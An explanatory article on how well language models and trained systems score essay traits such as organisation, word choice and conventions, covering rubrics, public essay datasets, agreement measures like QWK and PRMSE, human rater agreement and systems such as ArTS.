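# How reliably language models score essay traits such as organisation, word choice and conventions

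## What trait scores are and how agreement is measured

Automated essay scoring is the use of computer programs to grade student writing. The first programs date from the 1960s, and for most of the field's history they produced one number per essay, an estimate of the overall grade a human reader would give. Many teachers and testing agencies give separate scores for traits such as organisation, word choice and conventions, so that students know what to work on. They use a rubric, which sets out a scale for each trait and describes every score level. Large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can take a rubric and an essay and return a full set of trait scores within seconds. Whether those scores match the ones trained human raters give depends partly on which traits people mean and how they measure a match.

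### Holistic and analytic scoring

Holistic scoring gives an essay a single score for overall quality, while analytic scoring gives it one score for each trait. People used both methods before computers did. Collins (2004), in *Six Traits Writing in the Buffalo Schools*, dates their popularity in American colleges to the mid-1970s, when open enrolment created a need for placement tests in writing. Holistic scoring was cheap and reliable enough for placement. Colleges that could afford analytic scoring chose it because they learned more from it about the students' writing. The usual traits then were ideas, grammar and usage, organisation, wording and style, and raters added the trait scores together.

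Scoring has to be more accurate when traits are reported separately. If a rater scores organisation a point too high and conventions a point too low, the errors cancel out in the total, but a student who sees the separate scores may practise the wrong skill.

The best-known set of traits comes from the Northwest Regional Educational Laboratory, a research organisation in Oregon now called Education Northwest. According to Collins, a group there worked with teachers from Oregon and Montana in the mid-1980s on a writing assessment and a way of teaching to go with it. In ASCD's *The Trait Lady Speaks Up* (2006), Ruth Culham, one of the originators, said the traits were 20 years old, which fits that date. The group later split. Vicki Spandel's half kept the name "6 Traits" and Culham's half used "6+1 Traits". The extra trait, presentation, covers handwriting, fonts and layout. The laboratory's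 *6+1 Trait® Writing Scoring Continuum* marks it as optional, and a program that receives only plain text cannot judge it. Education Northwest no longer trains teachers in the model, but its *Looking for 6+1 Traits?* still offers the rubrics, with an update from 2021.

The six traits are these:

- Ideas, which many rubrics call content, is how clear and focused the main point is and how well relevant detail supports it.
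- Organisation is the structure of the piece, including its opening, the order of its points, the transitions between them and the ending.
- Voice is the sense of an individual writer who cares about the topic and is addressing a reader.
- Word choice is how precise, natural and vivid the vocabulary is.
- Sentence fluency is the rhythm and variety of the sentences, most noticeable when someone reads the piece aloud.
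- Conventions is the writer's control of spelling, punctuation, capitalisation, grammar and usage.

The traits overlap more than the list suggests. The laboratory's scoring continuum counts paragraph breaks under both organisation and conventions. A later six-point version, Education Northwest's *Grades 3–12 Traits Rubric for Ideas* and its companion pages for the other traits (2013), no longer lists paragraphing under conventions. But it lowers the word choice score for misused parts of speech and the sentence fluency score for run-on sentences, and a rater could equally well count both as grammar errors. Because of this overlap, there will be some correlation between trait scores even when a scorer follows the rubric perfectly.

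The same rubric also ties conventions to the student's grade level and to skills the class has covered. A scorer who does not know the writer's age cannot apply that part properly and will probably score a nine-year-old too harshly.

Scales also vary. The continuum has five levels but describes only levels 1, 3 and 5 in detail, and the Buffalo schools used four- and six-point versions to fit New York's state tests. A score of 4 for organisation is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which scale was used.

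Still, two traits can come apart within a few sentences. Take this invented passage by a student who wants school to start later:

> Every mornin at six my little brother waits for the bus in the dark. He cant see the cars and the cars cant see him, that is the first thing a later start wood fix. the second comes in class, were a kid who got up at five dosent lern much befor lunch. Start school at nine and my brother waits in the sun light, than he walks in awake.

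The passage opens on a scene, takes up two reasons in turn, and closes by going back to the bus stop and then the classroom, in the order in which they first came up. On a six-point scale a rater could reasonably give its organisation a 5. The same four sentences contain more than ten errors, several of them in everyday words, and a 2 for conventions would be fair. A holistic score would probably land somewhere in between and hide the difference. (A real essay would be longer, and few raters would want to score organisation on so little text.)

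### The public essay collections

Most research on automated trait scoring uses a few public collections of human-scored essays, and the collection a study uses determines which traits it can cover.

The most used is ASAP, which takes its name from the Automated Student Assessment Prize, a 2012 competition on the data-science website Kaggle. It holds just under 13,000 essays by American students in grades 7 to 10, on eight writing tasks (a writing task is the question the student answers). The original release had trait scores for tasks 7 and 8 only. Mathias and Bhattacharyya (2018), in *ASAP++*, supplied trait scores for the other six. The combined collection looks like this, going by the descriptions of Jong, Kim and Ri (2023), in *Review of feedback in Automated Essay Scoring*, and Do, Kim and Lee (2024), in *Autoregressive Score Generation for Multi-trait Essay Scoring*:

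| Task | Kind of essay | Essays | Traits | Trait scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Argumentative | 1,783 | Content, organisation, word choice, sentence fluency, conventions | 1–6 |
| 2 | Argumentative | 1,800 | Content, organisation, word choice, sentence fluency, conventions | 1–6 |
| 3 | Response to a source text | 1,726 | Content, prompt adherence, language, narrativity | 0–3 |
| 4 | Response to a source text | 1,772 | Content, prompt adherence, language, narrativity | 0–3 |
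| 5 | Response to a source text | 1,805 | Content, prompt adherence, language, narrativity | 0–4 |
| 6 | Response to a source text | 1,800 | Content, prompt adherence, language, narrativity | 0–4 |
| 7 | Narrative | 1,569 | Content, organisation, style, conventions | 0–3 |
| 8 | Narrative | 723 | Content, organisation, voice, word choice, sentence fluency, conventions | 1–6 |

Prompt adherence means staying on the topic that the task sets. Narrativity, despite its name, means how well the response hangs together.

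Content is the only trait scored on all eight tasks. Organisation and conventions are scored for 5,875 essays, and word choice and sentence fluency for 4,306. Voice is scored only in task 8, which has 723 essays, so any figure for voice from this collection comes from one narrative task.

Pooling the tasks gives bigger samples, but it canKombine different skills under one trait name. Mathias and Bhattacharyya wrote separate guidelines for each of their six tasks. In *Beyond Holistic Scores*, Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2026) argue that a trait with the same name can therefore mean different things in different tasks, and that an average across tasks mixes them up. They used only task 1 for that reason. Their worry seems fair, since good organisation in an argument about computers is not obviously the same skill as good organisation in a story. The relation between trait scores and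 overall scores also varies by task. Jong and colleagues explain that the overall score in tasks 7 and 8 is a kind of sum of the trait scores, while in the first six tasks the two are independent.

*Language Learner Insight, Proficiency and Skills Evaluation (ELLIPSE) Corpus* describes a collection of about 6,500 essays by English learners in grades 8 to 12, written for annual state-wide tests in the United States on 29 writing tasks. Two trained raters scored each essay for overall proficiency and for cohesion, syntax, vocabulary, phraseology, grammar and conventions, on a scale from 1 to 5 in half-point steps. Nearly all of these traits concern language. There is no score for ideas, organisation or voice, and cohesion is the trait closest to organisation. Some researchers, including Do and colleagues, call this corpus the Feedback Prize data, after another Kaggle competition.

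DREsS covers students who write English as a foreign language, and has scores for three broad traits (content, organisation and language) on the same half-point scale from 1 to 5. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, used two parts of it. One has 1,979 usable classroom essays by undergraduates, and the other has 6,508 essays from older collections, whose scores were converted to a common rubric when DREsS was built. They left out a third part, which consists of synthetic essays. They also used ASAP 2.0, a collection of 24,728 essays that is easy to confuse with ASAP++ but has only holistic scores.

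Jong and colleagues list two smaller collections that fill some gaps. One has 1,003 argumentative essays by fairly advanced learners of English, scored for organisation. The other has 5,046 responses to a text, written by pupils in grades 4 to 8 and scored for organisation, style and other traits. Jong and colleagues warn that "style" in the second collection has a different meaning from "style" in ASAP.

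### The two kinds of automated scorer

A trained system is a program that learns from essays scored by human raters to predict the scores those raters would give. For example, Do and colleagues further trained T5, a general language model from Google, on ASAP and ASAP++ to write out an essay's trait scores as a line of text.

A prompted model is a general language model that scores essays from instructions, without being trained for the task on scored essays. The instructions can be as short as a list of trait names and a scale, as in one of the two versions Kucia and colleagues tried, or as long as a full rubric with a sample essay for every score level, which Favero and colleagues used.

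### Measures of agreement

Researchers evaluate either kind of scorer by comparing its scores with reference scores. A reference score may come from one human rater, the average of two, or a procedure in which another rater settles disagreements. In the formulas below, $h_i$ is the reference score of essay $i$, $m_i$ is the model's score, and $n$ is the number of essays.

Exact agreement is the percentage of essays on which $m_i = h_i$. Agreement within one point also counts essays on which the two scores differ by no more than one point. Both measures are simple, but they are easy to misread because they depend on the scale. On a 0–3 scale, a model that gave every essay a 2 would be within one point of the reference score on every essay except those with a 0. Exact agreement is much harder to get on the half-point scale of ELLIPSE, which has nine possible scores.

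Mean signed error gives the direction of the mistakes:

$$\text{mean signed error} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(m_i - h_i)$$

A negative value means the model scores too low on average. A value of zero may mean that the model makes no errors, or that its overly high and overly low scores cancel out.

The correlation coefficient $r$ measures whether the two sets of scores rise and fall together:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (h_i-\bar h)(m_i-\bar m)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (h_i-\bar h)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (m_i-\bar m)^2}}$$

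Here $\bar h$ and $\bar m$ are the averages. A constant difference between the two scorers does not affect the correlation, so a model that scores every essay two points too low can still have a correlation of 1.

Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) is the measure that most of the field reports. It corrects agreement for chance and penalises large disagreements most. The formula is

$$\text{QWK} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{a,b} (a-b)^2\,O_{ab}}{\sum_{a,b} (a-b)^2\,E_{ab}}$$

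In this formula, $a$ and $b$ are score levels. $O_{ab}$ is the share of essays to which the human gave $a$ and the model gave $b$. $E_{ab}$ is the share expected if the model's scores were randomly shuffled among the essays. A two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and agreement below chance gives a negative value.

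The same quantity has a second form, which makes its behaviour easier to see:

$$\text{QWK} = 1 - \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (m_i-h_i)^2}{s_h^2 + s_m^2 + (\bar m-\bar h)^2}$$

The numerator is the model's mean squared error. The denominator contains $s_h^2$ and $s_m^2$, the variances of the human and model scores, both computed by dividing by $n$. So QWK compares the size of the errors with the spread of the scores.

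One more measure, the proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE), deals with the fact that human raters make mistakes too. Let $T_i$ be the essay's true score, meaning the average it would get from an unlimited number of trained raters. Then

$$\text{PRMSE} = 1 - \frac{\text{mean of } (m_i - T_i)^2}{\text{variance of } T_i}$$

A PRMSE of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than giving every essay the average score. Nobody can observe $T_i$, but if two people have scored at least some of the essays, the analyst can estimate rater error from the differences between their scores and subtract it from both the numerator and the denominator. Inconsistent raters lower QWK even when the model is good, and PRMSE is designed to avoid this. However, *ASAP++* mentions a single annotator per essay, so rater error can't be estimated for that dataset without a second set of scores.

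### Why the same error can give different values

Suppose humans give eight essays the scores 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5 and 5, and a model scores each essay one point lower. The model's scores have the same order and distances between them as the humans' scores, so the correlation is 1. The mean squared error is 1, each set of scores has a variance of 1.25, and the squared difference between the averages is 1. QWK is therefore 1 − 1/(1.25 + 1.25 + 1), or about 0.71.

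If the human scores are instead 3, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4 and 4, and the model makes the same mistake, the correlation and the mean squared error are both still 1. But each variance is only 0.25, so the denominator falls to 1.5 and QWK is 0.33.

In a third case, the humans give the original scores from 2 to 5, and the model gives the four weaker essays a 3 and the four stronger ones a 4.

| | Wide spread, one point low | Narrow spread, one point low | Wide spread, model uses only 3 and 4 |
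|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| QWK | 0.71 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Mean signed error | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Exact agreement | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Within one point | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| PRMSE, if the human scores contain no error | 0.20 | −3.00 | 0.60 |

It follows that QWK values for traits with different spreads are not directly comparable. If raters use most of the scale for content and bunch their conventions scores around the middle, a model that is equally far off on both will get a lower QWK for conventions. The gap would then reflect the scores that students happened to get, at least in part, and it would be a mistake to read it as a gap in the model's ability. (PRMSE does not escape the problem, as the table shows.)

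Pooling tasks with different scales has the opposite effect, inflating QWK because it widens the spread of scores. Overall scores in ASAP range from 0 to 3 on some tasks and from 0 to 60 on task 8. Do and colleagues computed QWK separately for each task because pooling would have raised their system's QWK for overall scores to 0.99.

Merging score levels also changes the measured agreement. Favero and colleagues reduced the six-point scale of task 1 to three levels by joining 1 with 2, 3 with 4 and 5 with 6. They give sensible reasons, including that six-point distinctions are often of little use to students. But merging the levels this way in the first example above lowers QWK from 0.71 to 0.50 and raises exact agreement from 0% to 50%, even though no essay has been rescored. Any comparison of figures from a three-level and a six-level study therefore needs a warning.

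### The 0.70 threshold

The usual pass mark for QWK is about 0.70. Williamson, Xi and Breyer, researchers at the Educational Testing Service (the American organisation behind the GRE and TOEFL tests), set it out in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (2012). They applied the same limit to correlation, where the reasoning is easiest to follow. A correlation of 0.7 means that the machine's scores account for about half of the variance in the human scores (0.7 squared is 0.49), and they took this as the point where signal begins to outweigh noise. The limit is still a convention, and a QWK just above 0.70 is little better than one just below it.

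Their framework also set conditions that people quote less often. Agreement between machine and human should be no more than 0.10 below agreement between two humans, and the average machine score should be within 0.15 standard deviations of the average human score. The first model in the table meets the QWK threshold with 0.71 but fails the condition on average scores, because it scores every essay a full point too low. That difference is about 0.9 standard deviations, or six times what the framework permits. The condition on human agreement matters just as much for trait scores, since raters agree more on some traits than on others.

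### Rater effects, reliability and validity

Research on human raters has names for the ways in which scores go wrong, and the names carry over to models.

Severity is a rater's tendency to score lower than the reference across essays, and leniency is the opposite. Mean signed error measures both. It must be calculated separately for each trait, because a rater can be severe on conventions and lenient on content. Severity is the least serious of these problems if it is constant. In the first two cases in the table, adding one point to every score would give perfect agreement.

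Scale compression occurs when a model uses a narrower range of scores than the human raters do, as the third model in the table does. Its mean signed error is zero, so a check for severity would not reveal the problem, but it scores the weakest writers a point too high and the strongest a point too low. Kucia and colleagues look for compression by comparing the standard deviation of the model's scores with that of the human scores. Adding a constant to the model's scores does not correct compression. Stretching them can sometimes help, but here it could not separate the essays that humans scored 2 from those they scored 3, because the model gave them all the same score.

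Halo is the influence of a general impression on scores that should be separate. A rater shows a halo effect if the misspellings in "dosent lern", from the passage about the school bus, lead them to lower the organisation score to 3. Halo is hard to prove from scores alone because good writers tend to be good at several things, so trait scores would correlate even if every rater judged each trait on its own.

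Repeatability is how consistently a model gives the same essay the same score. A language model's output is partly random, and a setting called temperature controls how random. Kucia and colleagues set it to 0, which makes the output close to fixed, while Favero and colleagues left the models they ran themselves at the default of 0.8. A study that scores each essay only once cannot measure repeatability, whatever its QWK.

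Repeatability is one kind of reliability, which is the consistency of scores over repeated scoring or between raters. Validity is whether a score measures the trait it is supposed to measure. A model that gives every essay a 3 is perfectly repeatable but useless. A model that scores organisation by counting words like "first" and "however" would also be consistent, and it might agree with human raters fairly well, because organised writers do use such words. But it would miss the organisation of the school-bus passage almost entirely.

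High agreement with human raters is therefore evidence of validity, but weaker evidence than it looks. For trait scores, one reason is that a model can reach high agreement on a trait it hasn't assessed. Suppose the human raters gave the eight essays organisation scores of 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5 and 5, and conventions scores, in the same order, of 2, 3, 2, 3, 4, 5, 4 and 5. A model that judges organisation perfectly, ignores spelling and grammar, and reports its organisation score again as its conventions score would have a QWK of 0.80 for conventions, comfortably above the usual threshold. It would still miss the difference between organisation and conventions that the human raters saw in four of the eight essays.

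## How well human raters agree on each trait

When two trained people score the same trait of the same essay, their agreement is usually below the 0.70 that test developers ask of a machine. The size of the gap depends partly on the trait, but often more on who the raters were and how they worked.

### Agreement between two raters

Three essay collections have two human scores per essay for a wide set of traits. The first is the pair of narrative tasks in ASAP, numbers 7 and 8, for which *MADRAG* (Keramati, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports the QWK between the two raters. The second is *ICLE++* (Li and Ng, 2024), a set of 1,006 persuasive essays by university students learning English as a foreign language. Li and Ng trained more than 30 undergraduate applicants and hired the six whose practice scores came closest to the expected ones. Two of the six scored each essay on ten traits, from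 1 to 4 in half-point steps. *A Unified Framework to Elicit Structured Feedback for Interpretable Multi-Trait Essay Scoring* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes the third, CFMS-34, in which two experts in Chinese language education scored 951 essays by primary school pupils on 34 narrow sub-traits, from 0 to 5.

The table gives the QWK between the two raters. When several of a collection's scores fit one row, the table gives the lowest and highest. The ICLE++ column follows Li and Ng's mapping of their traits to the ASAP++ traits.

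| Trait | ASAP task 7 | ASAP task 8 | ICLE++ | CFMS-34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas or content | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.25–0.52 |
| Organisation | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.32–0.56 |
| Style | 0.54 | – | – | – |
| Voice | – | 0.47 | – | – |
| Word choice | – | 0.48 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Sentence fluency | – | 0.51 | 0.69–0.72 | 0.42 |
| Conventions | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.70 | −0.01–0.49 |
| Overall quality | – | – | 0.81 | 0.57 |

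Raters agree least on voice in task 8, though not much less than on word choice. The ranking of traits also changes between collections, with conventions highest in task 8 and lowest in CFMS-34. Agreement on ideas drops from 0.69 to 0.53 between two narrative tasks in the same collection, a larger difference than between any two traits in task 8.

Li and Ng also report Krippendorff's alpha, which works for any number of raters:

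$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the average disagreement between raters on the same essay, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if scores were unrelated to the essays. As with QWK, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance level. Alpha is 0.661 for organisation and 0.602 for coherence, the lowest of the ten traits. Li and Ng suggest that people share an idea of a well-organised essay (an introduction, three paragraphs with a point each, and a conclusion), while judging whether ideas connect logically takes more interpretation. That is plausible, though the difference is small.

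On every trait, between 31% and 40% of the essays got scores exactly half a point apart, mainly because some raters gave a 2.5 to an essay that was nearly a 3 and others rounded up. Larger disagreements were rare except on two traits. For thesis clarity, 21% of the essays had scores more than half a point apart, because the raters had no rule for a thesis that was clear but never stated. For prompt adherence the figure was 19%, because some writing tasks consisted of two claims and the raters differed on whether an essay had to address both. QWK is 0.69 for both thesis clarity and sentence structure, even though only 7% of the essays had scores more than half a point apart for sentence structure. The students' thesis clarity scores were more spread out, which raises QWK.

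In CFMS-34, the two experts had trouble agreeing on conventions, which many people would expect to be the easiest trait to agree on. QWK is 0.49 for writing characters correctly, 0.17 for punctuation, 0.12 for handwriting and −0.01 for formatting. The experts' formatting scores were unrelated, even though 79% of them were within one point of each other. A difference in severity alone would not have brought QWK down to zero. Low variation doesn't explain the result either, because formatting scores were about as spread out as those for most other sub-traits. Yang and colleagues do not offer an explanation, but perhaps the experts were looking at different things on the page.

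Raters sometimes agree more when a trait is broken into parts. In *Toward Subtrait-Level Model Explainability in Automated Writing Evaluation* (Andrade-Lotero, Becker and colleagues, 2025), a study from the education company Pearson, four subject experts scored 225 middle-school responses, with two readings of each. QWK was only 0.34 for the trait "purpose and organisation", but higher for its four parts: 0.67 for the introduction, 0.68 for the conclusion, 0.52 for the paragraphs and 0.49 for transitions. The experts seem to have agreed on the parts but weighed them differently.

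The raters' working conditions probably lowered all of these figures. The responses came from 45 writing tasks in mixed order, and the scoring software did not show the task next to the response. Raters can judge whether an essay has a conclusion without seeing the task, but they can't easily tell whether its vocabulary suits the subject, and QWK for that judgement was 0.38. Raters in a real testing programme work through one task at a time, so 0.34 is a poor guide to how well people can agree on organisation.

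### The missing second rater in ASAP++

The other six ASAP tasks have no human agreement figures for traits because *ASAP++* had only one annotator per essay. *Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?* (Kundu and Barbosa, 2024), which uses the trait scores for task 1, also describes a single annotator. Yang and colleagues list ASAP++ as having two raters in a comparison of datasets. They may have been thinking of the original ASAP competition data, which do have two, but the dataset's own description is the better authority.

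Human agreement on individual traits is unknown for 10,686 of the 12,978 essays, including every argumentative one. Researchers therefore can't tell whether a model's QWK of 0.60 for organisation on task 1 is well below what a second person would achieve or about the same. Nor can they check Williamson, Xi and Breyer's condition that a machine should come within 0.10 of human agreement. For this reason, Keramati and colleagues used only tasks 7 and 8.

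### Eighty raters on the same essays

When only two raters score an essay, it is hard to tell whether a disagreement is typical or due to one unusual rater. The Global Rating Archive of the International Corpus Network of Asian Learners of English (ICNALE) has only 140 essays, four of them by native speakers, but 80 trained raters with different first languages and occupations scored every one. They judged English as a means of communication between non-native speakers and did not hold the students to native-speaker norms.

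Each rater first gave a holistic score from 0 to 100 and then scored ten aspects from 0 to 10, with half points allowed. With five ratings missing, that makes 123,195 ratings. Bannò, Knill and Gales (2026), in *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment*, computed Krippendorff's alpha for all 80 raters and again for the 12 most consistent ones:

| Group | Aspect | Alpha, all 80 raters | Alpha, 12 selected raters | One rater's correlation with the 12-rater average |
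|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Intelligibility | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| Language | Complexity | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Language | Accuracy | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| Language | Fluency | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| Content | Comprehensibility | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Content | Logicality | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Content | Sophistication | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Content | Purposefulness | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
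| Attitude | Willingness to communicate | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| Attitude | Involvement | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| – | Holistic score | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.78 |

To choose the 12, Bannò and colleagues fitted a Rasch model to each of the eleven scores. The model explains a rating by the student's ability $\theta_n$, the rater's severity $\lambda_r$ and the difficulty $\tau_k$ of getting from score $k-1$ to score $k$:

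$$\ln\frac{P(\text{score } k)}{P(\text{score } k-1)} = \theta_n - \lambda_r - \tau_k$$

Once fitted, the model predicts what each rater should give each essay and how much random variation to expect around that prediction. A statistic called infit compares the actual variation with the expected amount, and equals 1 when the two match. Erratic raters have an infit well above 1. An infit well below 1 means the scores are suspiciously regular, perhaps because the rater rarely strayed from the middle of the scale. Bannò and colleagues kept only the raters whose infit was between 0.5 and 1.5 on every score, which excluded 68 of the 80.

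Alpha roughly doubles after the selection, partly because the method keeps raters whose scores fit a common pattern. Infit does not screen out harsh or lenient raters, since the model gives each rater their own severity. Alpha counts differences in severity as disagreement, so some of the disagreement that remains among the 12 can be corrected. Bannò and colleagues do this by calculating a "fair average" for each essay, the score the model predicts for a rater of average severity. They needed a dependable reference to test whether language models can identify a student's strengths and weaknesses.

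The two attitude aspects have the lowest agreement before and after the selection, and Bannò and colleagues call them inherently more subjective. They are probably the closest aspects in the archive to voice. Together with the 0.47 from ASAP, their low agreement gives some reason to think that voice is harder for raters to agree on than the other traits.

Raters agree most on holistic scores in both ICNALE and ICLE++. A likely cause is that errors on separate traits partly cancel out in an overall judgement. The order of scoring can't be the cause, because ICNALE's raters gave the holistic score first, while Li and Ng told the ICLE++ raters to give it last. Whatever the cause, human agreement on overall scores is too high a standard for a model's trait scores.

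### Halo in human raters

Agreement between raters does not show that they judged the traits separately. Two people who both let a general impression decide every score could agree closely. Bannò and colleagues cite work on this halo effect going back to 1920. The ICNALE raters scored each essay holistically first, which seems likely to encourage the effect.

The ICLE++ raters distinguished between the traits to some extent. Correlations between traits range from 0.28 to 0.69, and the correlation between organisation and technical quality (their name for conventions) is 0.34. A sample essay on prisons scored 4 for both vocabulary and thesis clarity, 3 for organisation and 2 for persuasiveness. The traits that correlate more strongly form two sensible groups, one of persuasiveness, development and coherence, and the other of sentence structure, vocabulary and technical quality.

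Kundu and Barbosa compared the ASAP++ trait scores for task 1 with the overall scores from the original ASAP raters. All five traits had similar correlations with the overall scores, between 0.62 and 0.67. In ICLE++, the corresponding correlations vary more, from 0.50 for thesis clarity to 0.72 for persuasiveness. The similar correlations in ASAP++ would be expected if the annotator's general impression of an essay had influenced every trait score.

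Real links between the skills or differences in essay length could produce the same pattern. In task 1, the two raters' overall scores correlate with word count at about 0.75, and students who write more may well do better on every trait. Length matters less in ICLE++, where most essays are between 500 and 600 words long.

With two raters, researchers can test for a halo effect by correlating rater A's organisation scores with A's own conventions scores, and then with B's conventions scores. If the two skills go together in the essays, both correlations will be high. If the link exists only in A's judgement, the first correlation will be higher than the second. Researchers can't run this test on tasks 1 to 6 of ASAP++, because those tasks had a single annotator. The test also misses any halo that both raters share, for example if the same misspellings lead both of them to give lower organisation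 scores.

### What noise in the human scores does to a model's results

Disagreement between raters limits how well any model can appear to do. Suppose a rater's score is the true score $T$ plus a random error, and that two such raters have a correlation of $\rho$ with each other. A model's correlation with one rater's score $h$ is then

$$r(m,h) = r(m,T)\,\sqrt{\rho}$$

If the reference is the average of $k$ raters, the errors partly cancel, and $\rho$ in the formula is replaced by

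$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

With $\rho = 0.5$, which is in the region of many of the values above, the results are as follows:

| | Compared with one rater | With the average of 2 | With the average of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A perfect model | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| A model exactly as accurate as one human rater | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.68 |

Neither model changes from one column to the next. Only the reference gets better.

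The ICNALE data fit this well. The formula predicts that one rater's correlation with a nearly error-free reference should be about the square root of the agreement between raters. For involvement, the square root of 0.41 is 0.64, and Bannò and colleagues found 0.64. For complexity both figures are 0.74, and for every other score the prediction is within 0.03. (The match is a little flattering, because each rater's own scores are part of the average.)

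Two common comparisons go wrong if researchers ignore this, and the first is between a model and the human raters. Keramati and colleagues compare models with the rounded average of two raters and print the agreement between those two raters alongside. Going by the table above, a model no better than one rater would get 0.58 against the average, while the two raters got 0.50 against each other. A model can therefore exceed human agreement without being more accurate than a person. Yang and colleagues warn that the two kinds of figure are not strictly comparable. A fairer test would compare a third rater with the same average.

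Differences in human agreement also affect comparisons between traits. If quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) behaves roughly like a correlation, a perfect model compared with a single ASAP rater would get about 0.83 for ideas in task 7 and 0.69 for voice in task 8. It would fail the usual threshold on voice only because the human scores are unreliable. PRMSE is designed to correct for error in the human scores.

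Yang and colleagues reduce the noise in human scores by testing only on essays that both experts gave the same overall score. But two experts who agree on the overall score can still disagree on the traits. The selected essays may also be easier to score, which would make the results look better than they would on a full set.

Averaging over more raters avoids that problem, but it removes only the errors that differ from one rater to the next. If all 12 raters lower the organisation score for poor spelling, the average will also be too low, and a model that judges organisation correctly will seem less accurate than one that makes the same mistake.

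## Systems trained on human trait scores

A trained system learns to score traits such as organisation and conventions from human scores, so its training data includes the raters' disagreements and habits. The best systems still reach a QWK of around 0.7 on most ASAP traits, provided they were trained on other essays from the same writing task.

### From counted features to embeddings

In 1966 Ellis Page, the American researcher who started the field, reported that a program's essay grades were indistinguishable from those of human raters. Early programs counted features that tend to go with good writing, such as length, and weighted them to approximate the human grade. Page and colleagues applied this approach to separate traits in 1997, as did Shermis and colleagues in 2002. In 2008 researchers compared the features computed by e-rater, the Educational Testing Service's program, with human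 trait scores for TOEFL essays. According to Li and Ng, e-rater adds up weighted scores for separate aspects of an essay, most of which a program can score without understanding the content.

Later methods improved on this, though the choice of features mattered more than the type of model. On ASAP task 1, a regression on short word sequences reaches a QWK of 0.536 for content. A regression on designed features, such as length, readability and error counts, reaches 0.678, and a neural network using the same features reaches 0.693. DistilBERT, a compact version of Google's language model BERT, reaches 0.713 using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words in their context. The pattern is similar for the other four traits, except that DistilBERT scores slightly below the feature-based network on word choice.

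The embeddings sometimes predict organisation poorly. DistilBERT and the feature-based network are about level on task 1 (0.67 and 0.66), but on task 2 DistilBERT gets 0.59 and the network 0.66. On two tasks from MEWS, a collection of essays by secondary school students, DistilBERT gets only 0.17 and 0.19, while the network gets 0.48 and 0.52. The researchers suggest that embeddings may contain little information about an essay's overall structure. The feature set includes some of this information directly, such as the number of paragraphs. Combining embeddings and features gives 0.52 and 0.53 for organisation on the MEWS tasks.

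This fix has a drawback. Length features helped most when the researchers added them to the embeddings for organisation, and length is a crude substitute for the order of ideas. (Experiments that shuffle an essay's sentences give a more direct test of BERT-type models.)

### ArTS: trait scores as a line of text

Until 2024, most multi-trait systems had a separate output layer, or even a separate model, for each trait. ArTS, the T5-based system by Do and colleagues, writes all the scores as one piece of text. It works like this:

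1. The input is the essay, preceded by the words "score the essay of the prompt" and the number of the writing task.
2. T5 reads the whole essay and then writes a trait name, a score, the next trait name, and so on.
3. The order is fixed: voice, style, sentence fluency, word choice, conventions, organisation, narrativity, language, prompt adherence, content and overall score. It runs from the traits with the fewest scored essays to those with the most.
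4. If a trait has no human score on that task, the model learns to write "nan" (not a number) in its place.
5. A simple program reads the scores out of the text.

T5 writes each word with the earlier ones in view, so every score can depend on the scores before it. For an essay $e$ and trait scores $s_1, \dots, s_m$, the model learns

$$P(s_1,\dots,s_m \mid e) = \prod_{k=1}^{m} P(s_k \mid s_1,\dots,s_{k-1}, e)$$

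Do and colleagues tested whether this dependence helps. The average QWK over the traits is 0.695 with the usual order, 0.686 with the order reversed, and 0.683 with 11 separate models, one for each score. Organisation gains more than most traits, from 0.649 with its own model to 0.672 in the sequence, while prompt adherence and style gain nothing. The average gain is small compared with the standard deviation over the five test rounds, which is about 0.02 for ArTS. A stronger argument for the sequence is that it needs one model instead of 11, and that model has only 220 million parameters. Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, trained in the same way, did worse.

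### Attempts to improve on ArTS

ArTS learns by predicting the next word, and this kind of training ignores the fact that scores are numbers. If the human score is 4, writing 5 counts as the same sort of error as writing 1. Do, Ryu and Lee (2024), in *Autoregressive Multi-trait Essay Scoring via Reinforcement Learning with Scoring-aware Multiple Rewards*, addressed this with a system called SaMRL. They started from a trained ArTS model and continued with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs and training makes the ones that earn a high reward more likely. One reward comes from the agreement measure itself:

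$$r_Q = \lambda\, Q_B + (1-\lambda)\, Q_T, \qquad \lambda = 0.5$$

$Q_B$ is the QWK over a batch of essays. It gives every essay in the batch the same reward, so Do and colleagues added $Q_T$, the QWK over the traits of a single essay. A second reward shrinks as the errors grow. Training also penalises the model for diverging from a frozen copy of itself, so that it keeps producing scores in the right format.

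With the larger T5 (770 million parameters), the average rises only from 0.702 to 0.705, and no trait changes by more than 0.01. Do and colleagues report that the improvement is statistically significant across the traits.

In RMTS, by Chu and colleagues, a large language model receives the rubric and writes a rationale for each trait. An ArTS-type model then scores the essay with the rationales as extra input. The version that uses a GPT model averages 0.708. Do, Ryu and Lee (2025) point out in *Teach-to-Reason with Scoring* that RMTS also needs the large model for every new essay, with a separate request for each trait.

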